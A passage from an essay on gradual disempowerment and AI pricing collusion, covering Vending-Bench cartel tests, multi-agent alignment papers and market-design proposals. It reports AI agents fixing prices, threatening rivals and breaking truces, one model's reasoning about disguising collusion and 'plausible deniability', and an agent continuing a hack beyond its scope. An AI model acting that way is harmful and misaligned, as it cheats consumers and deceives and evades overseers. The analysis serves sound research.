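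The cases also differ in whether the harm weakens people's ability to fight it. Paying four cents more for a litre of petrol doesn't stop a driver from voting for a price cap. Feeds fit the disempowerment argument better, because they can influence what voters think, including about regulating feeds. The experiment on X suggests that turning the ranking off may not reverse that influence.

### AI agents that run vending machines

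There is some evidence that newer AI agents also raise prices together. Andon Labs, which tests how AI models run small businesses, built a simulation called Vending-Bench 2 in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and sets its own prices. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

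In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel in the Arena. Its rivals ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The fan site Claude World says that all three agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. The news site Futurism reports that the model later wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the result doesn't show how it would set prices for an owner who also asked it to obey the law.

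Later models behaved similarly, but not equally often. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors. After one agreement it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and it threatened price wars against rivals who broke such deals. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

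GPT-5.5's refusals did not carry over to its successor. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, describes a July test in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rivals to sell drinks, which cost all three $1.50 a bottle, for at least $2.15. Once the others had agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. If customers all go to the cheapest machine, it then earns 64 cents on every bottle instead of 65 cents on a third of them. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

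These cartels look less stable than the arrangements that Q-learning programs reached in simulation, but the models formed them without long training in the market. Models have also formed cartels in settings other than vending machines. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer, told only to maximise profit, used an optional chat channel to form cartels in a simulated auction.

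The vending tests are still a poor match for the worry about individually harmless systems. In its written reasoning, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". An inspector could object to that model without looking at its rivals. The models also often noted that they were in a simulation, and nobody acted on reports of misconduct. In the tests TechRepublic describes, every email to management received the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon".

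If anything, the tests suggest that work on single models can help. In a market where customers go to the cheapest machine, one seller that refuses to join a cartel and charges less is enough to ruin it. If half of all sellers used a model that always refuses, and each market had three sellers, seven markets in eight would have at least one seller that refuses. But if every seller used the same model, all of them would refuse or none would, and an update could change what they all do at once.

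### Aligning agents and designing their markets

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026), a position paper, makes the bluntest recent case that work on single agents is not enough. It argues that alignment "does not compose". Even if each agent does what its specification requires, a group of them may not, and the problem returns when the group interacts with people and institutions. Großmann cites one experiment with agents built on models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for its models. Organisations of these agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

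Groups can also change what an agent is willing to do. Großmann quotes an agent in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but continued because it had an impossible task and "peers doing it". Großmann concedes that none of the experiments he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The same doubt applies to this incident, and even more to the vending machines.

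Pricing offers some better evidence for the argument, but it raises the question of whose wishes an agent should follow. A program that holds the price at €1.72 does what the station's owner wants, and only the drivers object. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its own user won't prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Misread sales data provides a clearer example of how agents that are each aligned with their own user can together produce a result neither user wants. Two owners who both wanted the competitive price could still end up at €1.72 if each program misread its sales data and underestimated how much drivers care about price.

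*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) has the most developed plan for what else to do if this argument is right. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. None could do the whole job, so testing each agent alone would miss what the network can do.

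Their plan has four layers: the design of the market in which agents trade, basic safety for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. Market design begins with insulation. Agents would reach outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check actions such as payments and outgoing messages before they took effect.

This could work inside a company that runs all the agents, or on a site like Amazon, which can set rules for its sellers' tools. But German petrol stations trade in an open market that nobody owns. Before the noon rule, 15,000 stations made about 300,000 price changes a day. At 30 seconds per change, only about 310 people working eight-hour shifts could have checked them all. But a checker who saw a price of €1.72 would have had no obvious reason to reject it.

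Tomašev and colleagues say that their four layers will together provide a robust defence if they fail for largely different reasons. If each layer misses a tenth of harmful outcomes, one in 10,000 gets past all four when the misses are independent, but one in ten does when every layer misses the same outcomes. Layers that all assess each agent's own conduct would miss the joint effects of many agents. Where there is no benchmark, as with feeds, even a monitor covering the whole network may have no standard for recognising those effects.

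Großmann's proposals include continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society and a requirement that whoever deploys an agent stays identifiable and accountable. The requirement would help people know whom to sue, and it sounds cheaper than building an insulated market, but it would not by itself give them grounds to sue. Every German petrol station already has an identifiable owner, and drivers still have no case against two owners whose programs keep prices high without an agreement.

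### Modest effects and existing law

A skeptic of these concerns can point to the small measured price increases and to the RealPage settlements, which needed no new law. American agencies have applied the same competition law to other industries. In March 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice told a court that hotel companies "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws", according to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*

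The vending tests partly support this view. Q-learning programs leave no agreement for a court to find, whereas the vending agents proposed prices to one another by email, which is the kind of evidence prosecutors look for. Existing competition law may therefore work better for AI agents that write to each other than for pricing programs that don't communicate. That advantage would disappear if agents learned to coordinate without writing to each other, and Fable 5's reasoning already included a remark about "plausible deniability". Inspecting agents more closely may not be enough either. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez) reports that a veto brought one language model's prices down to the competitive level, but another model's prices stayed above it under every kind of oversight tested.

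The measured effects were small partly because few sellers used the software, so their size offers limited reassurance. If every professionally managed building in Calder-Wang and Kim's rental data had used it, the share of a landlord's lost tenants who went to other landlords using the software would have been about three times as large. If AI agents spread through most of the economy, buyers would have fewer sellers to turn to that don't use them.

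The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a broader version of the sceptical view, that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects pass through people and institutions. Großmann agrees with this description but replies that institutions also adapt to AI, in ways that can create new risks. For example, many public bodies can consider every comment or application only because writing one takes effort. AI agents could easily send them thousands. The drift would then do some of its earliest damage to the institutions that are supposed to correct it.

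Existing law has done reasonably well where someone knows the right price, the harm is limited and there is a company to sue. It has done less about feeds, where nobody agrees on the right outcome. Neither case shows how well the law would work in a society whose government no longer needs most people's work or taxes. Relying on ordinary law in that situation means assuming that legislatures would keep listening to voters, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute.

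### Assistants on the customer's side

Capable AI might also help people notice and resist this kind of drift. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose include AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests, and better tools for forecasting and for bargaining as a group. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to build such things but doubts that they will solve the central problem. thezvi argues that people who let their AI systems act freely will outcompete people who keep checking them, so even well-meaning owners will give up control.

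The economist Tyler Cowen was not persuaded by the disempowerment argument. According to thezvi, Cowen assumes that people will own every AI system and therefore control it. The pricing cases suggest that ownership matters less than either writer implies. The owners of petrol stations and apartment buildings kept control of their pricing software, or could have taken it back at any time, but this did not help drivers and renters.

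An assistant that worked for the customers might do more. In the example of the two petrol stations, each cent of price difference moves 5 litres an hour of sales to the cheaper station. Suppose every driver gets an assistant that compares prices, and the figure rises to 20 litres. The competitive price then falls from €1.68 to €1.64, so drivers save four cents a litre if the stations compete.

If the stations coordinate, the assistants don't lower the price. When both stations charge €1.72, the assistants have no cheaper one to recommend, and €1.72 still maximizes the stations' combined earnings. With the assistants, a station that cut its price could gain up to 48 cents in the five minutes before its rival reacted, compared with less than eight cents without them. But if the two then competed the price down to €1.64, each would earn €3.20 an hour less than before, which would cancel the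 gain within nine minutes.

AI assistants that filter feeds face a similar limit. An assistant can make a user's evening more pleasant by hiding hostile posts, but creators would keep making them until a large share of their audience used such filters. The assistant would also be a recommender itself, since it would choose what its user sees, and a company that judged it by how often people came back would have the same incentives as a company running a video app. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI intermediaries to select and interpret more and more of what people read and watch, and count this as part of the drift.

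To bring the price down from €1.72, the drivers' assistants would have to act together, for instance by all refusing to buy from any station that charges more than €1.68. Each driver would be tempted to fill up at the nearest pump and leave the boycott to the others. The bargaining tools that Kulveit and colleagues propose would have to overcome that temptation, which comparing prices alone does not address.
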